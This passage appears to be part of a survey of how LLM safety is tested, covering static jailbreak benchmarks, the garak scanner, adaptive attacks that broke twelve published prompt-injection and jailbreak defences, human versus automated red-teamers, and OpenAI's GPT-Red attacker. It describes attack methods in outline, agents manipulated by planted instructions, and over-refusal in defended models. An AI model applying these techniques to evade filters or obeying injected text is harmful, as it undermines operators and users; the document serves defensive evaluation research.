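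| JailbreakBench | 100, plus 100 harmless requests | Public store of prompts, open to new submissions | Llama-3-70B | Share of goals on which the attack succeeds |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 37 techniques in the main experiment | A language model with a scoring guide, or a smaller trained model | Average usefulness, from 0 to 1 |
| MLCommons v1.0 | 264 | Twelve secret attacks, eleven of them in the results | Several language models, identities secret | Unsafe responses with and without an attack |

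### Scanning an application with garak

The suites above mainly compare models, but a company needs to test the application it is about to release. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) describe *garak*, a free scanner for this purpose that Nvidia now maintains. The shop from the first section could connect the scanner to its chatbot the same way its website does, so that the test would include the shop's system prompt and filters as well as the model.

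Garak mostly works through a set of stored "probes", each of which sends prompts aimed at one kind of weakness. Optional "buffs" vary the prompts, for example by paraphrasing or encoding them. "Detectors" then check the chatbot's responses using key phrases or trained classifiers. The shop gets a full log, a separate list of apparent failures, and a summary that puts the most successful probes first.

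One probe sends the DAN prompts that Shen and colleagues studied, and its detector looks for phrases such as "successfully jailbroken" in the responses. If the chatbot follows the prompt without using one of those phrases, the detector can miss the jailbreak. The standard probes don't cover the shop's rule against promising discounts. Someone has to write that rule down, then add a probe that tries to get a discount and a detector that recognises when the chatbot promises one. Derczynski and colleagues argue that a model without a policy can't fail a security test, because it has nothing to violate.

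They also acknowledge that following a fixed plan makes a test brittle and covers only a small part of what a user might type. Garak therefore includes an adaptive probe, in which a small language model reads each response and writes the next message. In an early test, this probe got toxic replies from all seven models it attacked. Toxic replies made up 1.0% of responses from GPT-3.5 and 26.7% from an older open-weight model. Every user can set up garak differently, and its developers say treating the results as a benchmark would be pointless. If the shop gets a clean report, it knows only that the probes it ran didn't trigger the detectors it used.

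### What static suites do well

Static suites are cheap to repeat. Souly and colleagues could run and score a dozen jailbreak techniques on all 313 questions in about 15 minutes, for less than a dollar. Repeating a test with human experts after every update would cost far more.

Fixed test suites are also good for comparing two versions of the same system. Suppose a chatbot refuses all 300 prompts in a suite, and after an update it answers six of them. If the two versions were equally robust, each changed result would be as likely to go one way as the other, and the chance that all six go in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)^6, or about 3%. The update probably made the chatbot worse, and the developer knows which six prompts to look at. Six answered prompts out of 300 would be weaker evidence if each version had been tested on a different set, because the second set might be harder to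 refuse.

The same method catches old failures that return. A developer who fixes a jailbreak can keep the prompt in the suite. If a later update undoes the fix, the next run will show it. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, recommends that companies hold back a release that does worse than the last one against the top three attack procedures. This rule is sensible as long as nobody takes a pass to mean that the weakness behind the prompt is gone. Old GPT-3.5 jailbreaks, for example, worked again when typos were added.

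### How suites wear out

A static suite becomes less informative as developers get to know it. They can overfit to it, improving the score without making the system much safer against other attacks. In a mild example from HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model to resist GCG, and the attack then succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% on Llama 2 7B Chat. The training also helped against other attacks, but less against those that work very differently from GCG. A developer who tested the model only with GCG would have overestimated its robustness.

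Leakage can have the same effect by accident. Developers train models on text from the web, which may include the benchmark's prompts and discussions of them. Developers also add some prompts to safety training on purpose. Chao and colleagues recommend their stored jailbreaks as training data for defences, which is a good use for them, but a model that has trained on a prompt will probably refuse it in a test. Derczynski and colleagues had this problem with garak's adaptive probe, which they trained on a public collection of harmful conversations that other developers had already used to make their models safer.

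MLCommons keeps its attack prompts secret to make overfitting and leakage less likely, but this means only reviewers it approves can check the prompts for mistakes. The secrecy is also incomplete, since the 264 original requests come from a public set of about 12,000.

A fixed test suite becomes less useful over time, even if no developer has trained on it. As attackers find new techniques, scores keep improving while less and less of the dataset resembles what people actually do, which Derczynski and colleagues call "dataset rot". Souly and colleagues found that GCG prompts worked on GPT-3.5 but not on GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B, possibly because the newer models had trained on them. Usage rules also change. OpenAI dropped its ban on military uses, for instance, so a request that was once forbidden may now be allowed. HarmBench and AILuminate also use single messages, and Cisco argues that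 such benchmarks understate the risk from attackers who keep trying over a conversation.

A suite is saturated when nearly every system gets the best possible score. A saturated suite can still catch old failures, but it can't show which of two systems is more robust or whether a new version has improved. OpenAI has replaced some of its tests for this reason (see the section on the UK AI Security Institute).

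### What no successes in 300 prompts means

Suppose a tester draws 300 attack prompts at random from a large collection, and none of them works. If a share p of the collection works, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. That is about 4.9% at p = 1%, and lower for any larger p. Statisticians therefore call 1% the 95% upper bound on p.

If none of n prompts succeeds, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is approximately 3/n (the rule of three). With JailbreakBench's 100 goals, zero successes give a bound of about 3%. With the 24 requests that MLCommons uses for each hazard, the bound is about 12%. A bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 prompts without a success.

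These bounds assume that the prompts are independent and that the judge catches every successful attack. A tester might make 300 prompts by putting 25 requests into each of 12 templates. If each template works either for every request or for none, she has run only 12 independent tests, and the bound is about 22%. If the prompts are independent but her judge misses 60.9% of successful attacks, as Llama Guard did in the JailbreakBench comparison, the bound for 300 prompts rises from 1% to about 2.5%.

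The rule also covers only prompts from the same source. Most benchmarks aren't random samples. At MLCommons, for example, two reviewers picked 24 requests for each hazard from 75 candidates and preferred short, clear ones that were easy to rewrite. A bound from such a suite applies to further requests of that kind, which may differ a lot from what the public sends.

An attacker's prompts are even less like a random sample, because attackers look for prompts that work. The AIM template failed on all 100 goals when tested on GPT-4. If we treat those goals as a random sample, AIM would probably work on at most 3% of similar goals. That may well be true, but the bound applies only to AIM, and the random-search attack succeeded on 78 of the same 100 goals.

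An attacker can do well even with techniques that are already in the tester's collection. In Souly and colleagues' main experiment, the best single technique scored an average of 0.74 on GPT-4o, and most of the others scored far lower. Choosing the best technique for each question raised the average to 0.95. Similarly, if 500 prompts in a collection of 100,000 work, a random sample of 300 has a 22% chance of containing none of them, even though an attacker needs only one.

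*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each one into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

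## Twelve published defences retested by adaptive attackers

Fixed attacks gave researchers false confidence well before chatbots were common. In the 2010s, many researchers tried to protect image classifiers from adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels them. One team would publish a defence that stopped the known attacks, and another would break it by varying one of those attacks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke several defences this way in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), and Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke more in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020).

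Language models had the same problem. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024), Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion got past the safety training of models in the Llama, Claude and GPT families. Derya and Sunar write in *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) that this work shows that tests without an adaptive attacker systematically overestimate robustness.

Even so, developers of new defences mostly kept testing them by replaying attack prompts from earlier papers, or by running a general-purpose attack on a small budget without adjusting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues, a team of 14 that includes Carlini and Tramèr and has members at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve recent defences against a more determined attacker. They released their paper, *The Attacker Moves Second*, in October 2025 and presented it at the USENIX Security conference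 in 2026. The original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

### How the attacks adapt

All the attacks repeat the same four steps. The attacker proposes prompts, scores how close each came to working, selects the most promising, and updates the method for the next round. The shop's second tester did this by hand when he noticed the price-match policy and based his next questions on it.

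The score has to show partial progress. Nasr and colleagues point out that if it records only success or failure, the attacker learns nothing from a near miss and is more or less guessing at random.

The gradient attack picks replacement words that should make a harmful answer more likely. Gradients worked very well on image classifiers, where a program using little compute could beat any human attacker. They are less reliable on text, because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount, and a small change in wording can shift the response unpredictably. Nasr and colleagues used gradients against only one of the twelve defences.

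The researchers used reinforcement learning against four of the twelve defences. A language model without safety training wrote a prompt, received the target's response and a score, and tried again, for five rounds. The researchers ran 32 of these sessions for each test case and used the scores to adjust the attacking model's weights, so that it got better at beating that defence. Against a defence called Data Sentinel, the early prompts all failed. Midway through training, the attacking model produced a few that partly worked, and it then improved them quickly.

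The search attack keeps a pool of earlier prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose weights stay fixed, writes new versions of some of them after seeing how they did. Another model rates each attempt from 1 to 10. The pool includes prompts of different lengths and styles so that the search can find several good approaches. Each search could send up to 800 queries to the target.

Finally, more than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the target's reasoning and actions as it processed their text, then revise the text and submit it again. Shorter attacks earned more points, which gave people a reason to keep working on attacks that had already succeeded.

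An automated attacker may score well without really succeeding. In one test, where the aim was to make a model print a certain phrase, the reinforcement learning attacker raised its score by repeating the phrase many times. Language models are known to tend to copy repeated text, so the higher score was not evidence about the defence. The researchers therefore checked all their attacks by hand.

### The defences and the results

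Only two of the twelve defences mainly target jailbreaks. RPO adds a protective text to the prompt, and its developers optimised this text against a collection of attacks. Circuit Breakers trains a model so that its internal processing is disrupted when it starts to produce something harmful.

The other ten defences target prompt injection. Spotlighting uses markers to show the model which text to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any outside material. StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of injections so that it learns to ignore them. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor each use a classifier to filter out suspected attacks.

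The remaining two rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel instructs a separate model to repeat a hidden key and ignore the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has probably overridden that instruction, and the system flags the text as unsafe. MELON runs an agent twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless one the second time. If the agent takes the same action both times, the action probably came from an injection and not from the user.

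Nasr and colleagues tested the two jailbreak defences on requests from HarmBench. For most of the others they used 80 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office work or plans travel while some of the material it reads contains planted instructions. AgentDojo comes with a fixed attack template, so readers can compare a defence's score against that template with its score against adaptive attacks.

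The AgentDojo figures in the table are for defences added to Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model, and MELON, whose figures are for Llama 3.3 70B. A dash means the defence has no static AgentDojo score because the researchers tested it on a different benchmark.

| Defence | Type | Target | Static or original ASR | Adaptive ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompt | Injection | 28% | 99% |
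| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt | Injection | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | Prompt | Jailbreak | – | 98% with reinforcement learning, 96% with gradients |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | Jailbreak | – | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | Injection | – | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | Injection | 2% as first reported, 5% in the retest | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filter | Injection | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | Injection | 26% | 94% |
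| PIGuard | Filter | Injection | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filter | Injection | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret | Injection | Missed almost no attacks in its developers' tests | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Secret | Injection | 23% | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The static score was badly misleading for MetaSecAlign and PIGuard, but it already showed weakness in several other defences. The fixed template succeeded 30% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defence, and 28% of the time with either Spotlighting or Model Armor. A developer who had run this simple test would have seen that the two defences did almost nothing to stop the template.

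On GPT-5 Mini, the static test showed no difference between the defences, because its template never worked, with or without a defence. The search attack succeeded in 75% of cases with no defence, 81% with Protect AI, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting. The drop from 75% to 47% is large for a test of 80 cases, although Nasr and colleagues say that prompt-based defences like Spotlighting add no robustness. Some of the drop may be luck, since the attack ran only one search per case and results vary a lot between searches. The researchers expect that several searches in parallel would also reach a high success rate on GPT-5 Mini.

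Without a description of how MELON works, the search attack still succeeded 76% of the time, because some of its prompts happened to trigger the harmful action only in the first run. When the researchers gave the attacking model a description of the defence, it quickly learned to write injections that behaved differently in the two runs, and the success rate rose to 95%.

The training-based defences failed because training on a fixed set of attacks teaches a model to resist those attacks and little else, as researchers already knew from image classifiers. With images, the only training that gave meaningful robustness generated new attacks against the model throughout, and it protected only against the types of attack used in training.

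Circuit Breakers had also failed an earlier test. Derya and Sunar cite a 2024 study in which Schwinn and Geisler achieved a 100% success rate against both released models with only three changes to an attack from the original evaluation. Their attack needed access to the models' internals, but it supports the finding that Circuit Breakers doesn't withstand a determined attacker.

### What filters cost and what they stop

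PIGuard resisted attacks best of the four filters on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it also blocked a lot of ordinary work. The agent completed 74% of its normal tasks with no defence and only 39% with PIGuard. It completed 72% with PromptGuard, but that filter barely slowed the search attack. Tuning PIGuard to block fewer harmless requests might also weaken its protection, but Nasr and colleagues did not test this.

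Many of the successful injections looked like routine office notes. A filter given such a note out of context can't block it without also blocking many real ones. The researchers say combining several filters did not stop their attacks either.

"The Attacker Moves Second" still describes filters as worth having. They are easy to add because the main model doesn't have to change, and they block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Most people who copy a jailbreak or an injection from a website probably won't spend an afternoon adapting it, so a filter that fails against an expert may still prevent a lot of misuse.

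### People compared with automated search

Nasr and colleagues report that participants beat every challenge in the competition, although some success rates in the paper round to 0.0%. Participants found 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

The competition and the search attack had 29 scenarios in common. At least one person succeeded in all of them, while the search attack succeeded in 20 (69%). This comparison favours people as a group, because many of them tried each scenario independently and the search attack had only a single run.

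Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the automated search, and the other two did worse than the search. The result shows that a large group of people can find attacks that one automated search misses, but not that a typical human tester outperforms the search.

The average success rate per submission is even harder to interpret. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. But on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate rose from 9.3% without PromptGuard to 23.8% with it. The filter probably didn't make the model that much easier to attack. Participants had very different levels of skill and didn't all try the same challenges, so these averages depend heavily on who submitted what.

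### Limits of the retest

The direct evidence on jailbreaks comes from RPO and Circuit Breakers. The reinforcement learning attacks on both used the probabilities the model assigned to possible words, which an ordinary chatbot customer can't see. Part of the score also came from the HarmBench classifier, which doesn't measure whether an answer is useful, so a rate of 100% doesn't mean that every answer would have helped a criminal.

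The attackers also had generous access in the prompt injection tests. In the search attack on the filters, they could see each filter's confidence score. A criminal who plants instructions in an e-mail usually gets no such feedback from the victim's system, but may be able to practise on their own account.

Nasr and colleagues warn against using the figures to rank the defences, because they tested them on different benchmarks and chose for each one the attack they thought most likely to work. They also left out a class of injection defences in which an agent plans all its actions before it reads any outside material. In most of their scenarios, planted instructions can't change such a plan, so the attacks would have failed. These defences suit only some tasks, because an agent often needs to read something before it can decide what to do next.

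The most obvious objection is that almost any defence breaks given enough time and computing power. Nasr and colleagues reply that they were testing whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. They accept that a defence can be secure because an attack would take more computing power than anyone has, as with good encryption, but a few days of processor time is far less than that.

In practice, the search attack rarely needed its full budget. When it succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defence, the median number of queries was 13. With the various defences added, the median was between 14 and 46. MetaSecAlign took a median of 37 queries, compared with 14 for the Llama model it is based on. (These medians leave out failed searches, and the attacker also had to pay for the models that wrote and rated the prompts.)

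Some defences made the attacker's work take two or three times longer, but a script can easily do the extra work. The delay could matter more if the operator watches for repeated attacks. None of the twelve defences includes account controls, so the tests can't measure how much it would help to suspend a user after 20 suspicious messages.

Nasr and colleagues also argue that no experiment can prove a defence robust. At best, a developer can report that people tried very hard to break it and failed. They recommend that developers spend time attacking their own defences by hand, make it easy for outsiders to attack them too, and tell human testers exactly how the defence works.

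### The same scenarios over 15 rounds

The retest used different attacks on different tasks, so it is hard to tell how much of the success came from adapting. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) kept the scenarios and models the same and compared attackers' success in the first round with their success over 15 rounds. Most of its 21 scenarios involve prompt injection or attempts to extract private data. In one, a model decides whether to accept a research paper, and the attacker writes the author's reply to the reviewers. Software checks the model's output for a specific failure, such as accepting the paper.

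Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked all three models, including themselves, five times per scenario. That made 945 contests. The attacker could see its earlier attempts and the replies, while the defender started each round in a new session. In the first round, attacks succeeded 0% of the time against Claude and GPT-5.4 and 1.0% of the time against Gemini. Over 15 rounds, the rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, and they were still rising at the end. (In the abstract on the ICML 2026 conference site, Jain and colleagues give a range of 8.3% to 19.0%.)

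Fifteen rounds also give the attacker 15 tries, so persistence alone could explain some of the increase. If each try independently had a 1% chance, at least one of the 15 would succeed about 14% of the time, which isn't far below the rate for Gemini. Jain and colleagues separated persistence from adaptation in a smaller experiment on three scenarios. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests. Attackers that had the same 15 tries but couldn't see this history won none of 36. A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, so in these scenarios the attackers succeeded mainly because they adapted.

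Memory helped the defender too. In another experiment, attacks succeeded in 57.4% of contests when the defender had no record of earlier rounds and in 31.5% when it did. An attacker can remove this advantage by opening a new chat for each attempt.

The researchers also replayed 62 successful attacks unchanged. They worked 67.2% of the time against the model each had originally beaten, but only 11.8% of the time against the other two models. A static suite built from attacks on one model can therefore make a different model look much safer than it is.

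The result of an adaptive test also depends on how good the attacker is. As the defender, Claude lost 14.3% of contests against itself and 2.9% against GPT-5.4. Attacking models sometimes refuse to write an attack, which lowers the measured success rate without making the defender safer. The count of successful attacks depended on the scoring rules too, rising from 108 in the 945 contests to 152 when the software also looked for forbidden text inside quotations and refusals.

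Jain and colleagues also tried a prompt-based defence, a paragraph telling the model to distrust later additions that contradict the main material. Across six scenarios, it cut the attack success rate from 40.7% to 25.9%. Successful attacks fell from 13 of 45 to none in the paper-review scenario, but stayed at 18 of 45 in one where the attacker tries to get a previous user's password. The paragraph seems to help against the particular trick it describes, and testing it only on paper reviews would have made it look completely effective.

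### A defence rebuilt after it failed

Derya and Sunar broke a published jailbreak defence, designed a replacement, and then attacked the replacement. The original defence, *JBShield* (2025), by Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, checks a model's internal activations for two signals, one associated with harmful content and one with jailbreaks. If it finds both, it treats the prompt as a jailbreak and adjusts the activations to steer the model towards a safe response.

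JBShield's developers had already tested it against a gradient attack modified to target the defence, and reported 0% success on Llama 3 8B. But Derya and Sunar say the developers didn't describe this attack in detail or publish its code. Derya and Sunar wrote their own attack, with full access to the model and the defence, and it succeeded up to 53.4% of the time against the detector and 30.7% against the full system. When they recalibrated JBShield with different numbers of example prompts, the rates reached 64.1% and 38.0%. JBShield flags a prompt only if it detects both signals, so an attacker only has to hide one.

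These percentages leave out requests for which the attack never produced a finished prompt. In the test that gave 53.4%, the attack produced one for 88 of 100 requests, so about 47 of the original 100 succeeded against the detector. A developer's claim to have used an adaptive attacker is weak evidence if nobody else can see how good the attack was.

The replacement, called RTV, checks activations in three layers of the model at the last five positions in the prompt. It flags any prompt that resembles neither ordinary harmless requests nor ordinary harmful ones. A plain harmful request can pass because the model should refuse it anyway. Derya and Sunar tried 164 prompts from the earlier attack on RTV, and it caught all of them at a setting meant to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts, harmless or harmful, by mistake.

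This was only a static result, since those prompts had been written to beat JBShield. Derya and Sunar then designed new attacks with full knowledge of RTV. The best one succeeded on 7% of requests and took on average 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield. The rebuilt defence held up much better against this type of attack.

Most of the new attacks ran for nearly all of the 600 steps allowed, so a higher limit might produce more successes. Derya and Sunar think the gain would be small, because the attacks that worked usually did so early, after 181 steps on average. However, they tested only one small model, and they were attacking their own defence, so an independent team would have more reason to keep looking for a weakness.

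The 7% figure is for attacks that add a string of optimised text to a request. PAIR, an older automated attack, may get past RTV more easily. It has a language model rewrite the request in natural-sounding language. RTV caught only 58% of 50 PAIR prompts, while the original JBShield had caught 77%.

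## Human testers compared with automated attackers

A developer who wants an adaptive test can hire people to attack the chatbot or have software do it. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, a crowd of people succeeded in all 29 shared scenarios, while one automated search succeeded in 69%. Scale AI, which does commercial red-teaming, found that its human testers often broke defences that withstood automated attacks. But Dreadnode, a security company that runs online hacking challenges, found that users succeeded more often when they automated their attacks.

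### Scale AI's testers

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) gave 240 harmful requests from HarmBench to a team of experienced red-teamers, most of whom had tested at least three leading models before release. The red-teamers attacked four defences, each of which modifies the small model Llama 3 8B. RR and CYGNET both use the circuit-breaker method from the previous section. LAT trains the model while disturbing its internal activations, and DERTA trains it to stop partway through a harmful answer and refuse.

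The testers worked in a chat window and saw only the replies. Each had up to 30 minutes per request and could send as many messages as they liked. If a tester got only part of a harmful answer, a colleague started again without seeing the earlier attempt. A reviewer checked each claimed success and could pass the request to one more tester. A jailbreak counted only if GPT-4o also judged the answer harmful.

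For comparison, the researchers ran six published automated attacks, including GCG and PAIR, with HarmBench's standard settings. All six put the whole attack into one message. The last column of the table counts a request as a success if any of the six worked on it.

| Defence | People | Best automated attack | Any of the six |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
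| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% (developers' own test) | 0% (developers' own test) |

Li and colleagues summarise the results as success rates above 70% for human testers against defences where automated attacks had single-digit rates. That describes LAT well, but human testers reached only 51.7% against RR, and the six automated attacks together reached 68.3% against DERTA. The zeros for CYGNET come from its developers' paper, which may have used a different system prompt.

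On RR, human testers succeeded on 124 requests and the six automated attacks together on 20, a gap far too large to be due to chance. The cause is harder to identify, because the testers could hold a conversation and the automated attacks couldn't. About 92% of the successful human attacks used more than one message, but nobody limited the testers to a single message, so we don't know how many requests they would have succeeded on with one. Crescendo, an automated attack that works through conversation, already existed, but Li and colleagues left it out because its code wasn't public.

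The researchers warn against treating the figures as a one-to-one comparison or as proof that human red-teaming is superior. They also say that people cost orders of magnitude more than the automated attacks, so a test with equal budgets might turn out differently. A successful attack on RR took 13.9 minutes on average. If each failed attempt used its full half hour, the attacks on RR took at least 87 hours in total, not counting reviews.

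A developer relying on the automated scores would choose CYGNET over RR, but human testers broke CYGNET more often. CYGNET's result also depends on its configuration. Its public chat site ends a conversation once the circuit breaker detects harmful content, while the API that the testers used lets it continue. Counting jailbreaks that worked only after the circuit breaker had detected harmful content would raise the human success rate from 70.4% to 77.5%.

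Human testers also noticed problems that an attack success rate doesn't measure. One reported that RR could produce gibberish when asked what doctors do, because the answer would mention disease. Another said they wouldn't want to use any of the four models because they all refused too much.

The testers did less well when they lacked expertise. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues used a model that had been through "unlearning", a procedure meant to remove hazardous biological knowledge. The testers had no technical background in biosecurity and struggled with the 30-minute limit, so the researchers removed it and ended the experiment after 240 hours of work. The testers recovered answers to 51.2% of 43 questions, while the six automated attacks together recovered 25.6%.

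### Dreadnode's challenges

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. In a typical challenge, the user has to make a chatbot reveal a secret. Users could type into a chat window or connect a script of their own. Those who used a script succeeded 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand.

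Both figures count each pairing of a user and a challenge once, however many prompts the user sent. Counted by prompt, only 1.97% of attempts succeeded. Repeated attempts therefore matter a great deal, and scripts can make many of them. In one challenge, a script got the secret on its 614th try.

Mulla and colleagues report an average of 472.5 prompts per automated session and 8.0 per manual one. Multiplied by the number of sessions they report, these averages give more than 560,000 prompts, far more than the dataset contains. If the manual average is right, automated sessions averaged about 72 prompts, still nine times as many. A simple calculation can assume that each user has one session per challenge and that tries are independent. With 72 tries, a script then needs only a 1.6% chance per prompt to succeed 69.5% of the time, while a person with eight tries needs about 7.8% per prompt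 to reach 47.6%. Automated attacks could therefore have a higher success rate per user even if each handwritten prompt were much more likely to work.

The users also chose their own methods. Someone who sent three prompts and left counts as a manual failure, while people who wrote a script were probably more skilled and more determined than the average visitor. The sorting rules may exaggerate this difference, because they initially labelled any session with ten or fewer prompts as manual and any with more than 1,000 as automated. But users had little reason to write a script for a challenge they had just solved quickly by hand, so the manual group also gets many of the easy wins.

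The automated group includes people who worked partly by hand. Of the 347 pairs that involved automation, 187 were hybrids of this kind, and they succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for automation alone. Mulla and colleagues still recommend the hybrid approach, with people finding promising ideas and scripts trying variations. The advice is sensible, but these figures don't show that hybrids work better. The hybrid rate may be lower because users turned to scripts only after failing to solve a challenge by hand.

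### Why the studies disagree

The term "automated attack" covers different things in these studies. Li and colleagues ran published programs with standard settings, while Dreadnode's users wrote scripts for the specific challenge they were attempting. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* therefore compares people who used scripts with people who didn't. An expert may well beat a ready-made program and do even better with a program of their own.

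The tasks also suited different attackers. A script can recognise a secret password as soon as it appears, then stop. Software finds it much harder to tell whether a chatbot has given a complete and harmful answer, and Li and colleagues had people check every success. Automated attacks did particularly badly on requests for harassment and bullying.

The studies also define success differently, and *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) points out that red-teaming has no standard definition of it. In the Scale AI experiment, up to three professionals worked on a request, and one confirmed jailbreak was enough. Dreadnode's figures count every individual user, including the 41.1% who never solved anything. If we count a Dreadnode challenge as beaten when anyone beat it, the gap between manual and automated attacks nearly disappears. The success rates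 that Mulla and colleagues list for each challenge show that people working by hand beat 28 of the 30 and users of automation beat 29.

### Kinds of automated attacker

The simplest automated attacker is a language model that writes a batch of prompts without seeing how the target responds. It uses one model call per prompt and doesn't optimise anything. In the Scale AI experiment, an attack of this type succeeded on at most 16.2% of requests against any defence.

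PAIR adds feedback from a judge that scores each response, and the attacking model uses the score to rewrite the request. TAP turns this into a tree search, in which the attacking model writes several versions at each step, drops the weak ones and develops the rest. Both methods search for requests that raise the judge's score, and each round requires calls to the attacker, the target and the judge.

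Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakRadar*, compared these two with 15 other attacks on nine models, using 160 forbidden questions. They limited most of the attacks that revise their prompts to 50 changes per question. TAP succeeded 65% of the time on average and PAIR 64%, so TAP's tree search added almost nothing. The random-search method from the JailbreakBench comparison did best, at 87%.

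These averages look high partly because the models answered 42% of the questions without any jailbreak. Llama 3.1 answered 39% when asked directly but none when the questions were placed inside AIM, the old template from Jailbreak Chat, apparently because it had learned to refuse the template itself.

The ranking changed completely when Chu and colleagues added eight defences at once, most of them filters. The success rate of every attack that started from a well-known template, including the random search, fell to about zero. TAP still succeeded 19% of the time and PAIR 16%, probably because their prompts are more varied and sound more natural. The most successful attack, at 36%, replaced suspicious words with harmless-looking ones. A company that tested only the model without its defences might therefore choose an attack that is useless against the finished product.

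The zeros don't prove security either. PromptGuard alone stopped the random search in this test, but Nasr and colleagues' adaptive prompt injections usually got past the same filter.

Conversational attackers spread the request over several messages and plan each one after reading the chatbot's last reply. They use more computing power per attempt because the model has to process the whole conversation again for each new message. But they can find weaknesses that single-message attacks would miss, such as the price-match policy that the shop's second tester used.

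A reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, can run such a conversation with little preparation. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver gave four of these models written instructions, and the models then planned and carried out attack conversations with nine other models without further help. The overall success rate on 70 harmful requests was 97.14%. That matches 68 successes out of 70, so the figure probably counts a request as a success if any of the 36 pairings succeeded on it. It should not be read as the chance that a given attacker breaks a given chatbot. Still, the setup needed no specialist, and the researchers describe the method as cheap and open to non-experts.

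Training the attacker by reinforcement learning takes the most resources of any approach, but mostly before the test, since the trained model can then attack many targets. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, trained attackers for both jailbreaks and prompt injections. They also rewarded variety, because attackers often find one trick and repeat it. By December 2025, OpenAI was using reinforcement learning to attack the agent in its Atlas browser, according to the company's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025).

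### How GPT-Red learns

GPT-Red is a much larger attacker of this kind. OpenAI trained it starting from GPT-5.5, using about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent production model (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*).

GPT-Red, the attacker, and the defending models train against each other, a method called self-play. For each exercise, the software picks a defending model and an ordinary task, such as answering a question from search results. It gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the defender upload private data, and one place to write, such as a single search result. GPT-Red tries drafts on the defender and revises them based on the results before submitting a final version.

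GPT-Red gets no reward if its attack breaks the rules, for instance by changing something a real attacker couldn't reach. Otherwise, GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one if it resists the attack and finishes its task. Training then adjusts both models. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards, so GPT-Red has to find new ones.

In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow type of attack. Training against many defenders made it look for the particular weakness of each. In one technique that emerged, the attacker writes text that imitates the target's reasoning, so that the target continues from it as if it had written the text itself.

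Wallace and colleagues also tested whether feedback helps an attacker that has had no such training. They compared an attacker that saw the earlier replies with one that made independent attempts, giving both the same number of queries. The attacker with feedback did better, and its lead grew with the number of queries. Jain and colleagues found the same in their 15-round contests.

### GPT-Red against people and GPT-5.6

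OpenAI compared its automated attacker, GPT-Red, with people by rebuilding scenarios from a 2025 prompt injection competition, none of which GPT-Red had seen in training. The target was GPT-5.1. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that the attacker succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and people in 13%. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched people when it couldn't try its attacks on the target first, and beat them when it could.

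The 13% seems to conflict with the competition in which people beat all 29 scenarios. Different ways of counting success may explain part of the gap. Wallace and colleagues say they compared average success rates, which would include every participant's weak attempts, while Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as beaten if anyone beat it. Wallace and colleagues add that GPT-Red isn't better than people in every way, since people may think of scenarios or types of attack that it would never produce.

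GPT-Red also attacked a live AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation, then got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 to sell for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. In a test of ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent, GPT-Red and an untrained GPT-5.5 did about equally well on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stopped making progress on the harder ones.

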